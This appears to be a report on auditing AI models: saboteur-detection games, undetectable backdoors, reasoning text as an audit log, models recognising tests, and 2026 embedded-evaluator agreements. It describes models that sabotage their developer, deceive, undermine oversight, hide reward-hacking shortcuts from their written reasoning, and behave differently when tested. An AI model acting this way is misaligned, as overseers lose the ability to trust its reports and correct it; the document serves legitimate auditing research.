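Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the easier case of models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. They trained three such models and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. The test needs harmless models because an auditor who accuses every model would catch every saboteur. But two are too few to measure the false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accuses 30 percent of harmless models would still clear both about half the time (0.7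 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Tools like these have also found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a run on 14 leading models, with 111 short instructions for starting conversations. The run brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Nobody has a complete list of these models' faults, so the share Petri found is unknown.

Some deliberately planted behaviours may be impossible for any auditor to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a back door to any classifier that nobody with realistic computing power can detect by querying it. They also proved that for certain kinds of network, even access to the weights and training data doesn't help, under standard assumptions that some mathematical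 problems are hard. These proofs concern a trainer who sets out to deceive, so they don't imply that accidental objectives are equally hard to find.

### Written reasoning as a log

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this text as a log, which is much easier than reading the weights. If a model writes that it will make a failing test pass by typing in the expected answer, the auditor knows what the model did and how.

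A language model's written reasoning differs from an ordinary log because the model produces it itself. In a slot machine, separate code records each event, whether or not the event reflects well on the maker. Nothing guarantees that a model's reasoning includes everything that influenced its answer. Linking the entries with hashes would show that nobody had altered the text later, but not that it was complete when written.

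The written reasoning is still informative because models often need it. For example, a model multiplies two long numbers more accurately if it writes down the intermediate results. But a shortcut may not require intermediate steps, so the model can take one without mentioning it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so counting only the open ones would have overstated the improvement.

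Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor who relies on written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, including whether any penalty or reward depended on that text. The auditor can't tell this from the reasoning alone, because a model that has learned to leave things out may still write reasoning that looks candid.

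Outside auditors also need the original text of a model's reasoning, because companies often show customers only a summary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an official test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an 83 percent chance of rating the test as more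 likely to be a test. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent.

Those models are now more than a year old, and signs that models recognise tests were still increasing between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can recognise a test and behave as usual, so recognition doesn't prove that a result is wrong. But it leaves the auditor unsure whether good behaviour will continue after the test.

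*AuditBench* includes a model with a planted version of this problem. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the methods that examine the model's internals helped. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who mentioned working at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

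Access to the network offers another remedy, which questioning alone can't provide. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a particular kind of note to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Using the model from before this training, they worked out how internal activity differed between test-like and ordinary prompts. They then shifted the trained model's activity towards the ordinary pattern, and it behaved more as it would in real use, even though the prompts still showed that it was being tested. The false confessions in *AuditBench* are a reason for caution, though, because changing a network's activity can also create behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

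Auditors can partly avoid the problem of a model recognising tests by studying records of its real use. But only the company has those records, so outsiders depend on what it agrees to show them.

### Who may audit in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

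Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR had begun work on these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

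Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports, needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level at which evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

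- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. A team of six will spend four months there.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix faults.

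Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually specific terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce can examine a handful of models with their unedited reasoning, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal models. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to redact any non-public information. Transluce can still state publicly what access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

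Apollo's terms are similar, though OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
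|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Secret subversion by models | OpenAI's own tests |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Narrow, and METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not unfavourable findings as such | Any non-public information |
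| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | Staff conversations need confirmation | Nothing on internal models |

Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. If employees contact Apollo's team without OpenAI's approval, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantial conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a company shouldn't set so many of the terms of its own investigation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

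In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic likewise acknowledged the lack of standards. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has an interest in the success of the industry it will evaluate.

The critics are right about OpenAI's promise, since two of the four assessors examine only one narrow subject and Transluce rejects the description. But the narrower agreements include some of the access that mattered most in the auditing games. Apollo gets relevant training data, and METR gets records of what the models did during training. The team that failed to find the objective in the experiment by Marks and colleagues had neither. However, no published agreement lets an assessor examine whatever it chooses, and a problem may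 lie outside the agreed scope.

Redaction can weaken even a broad audit. METR (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. By contrast, METR said the redactions in its spring report on four companies hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

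On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
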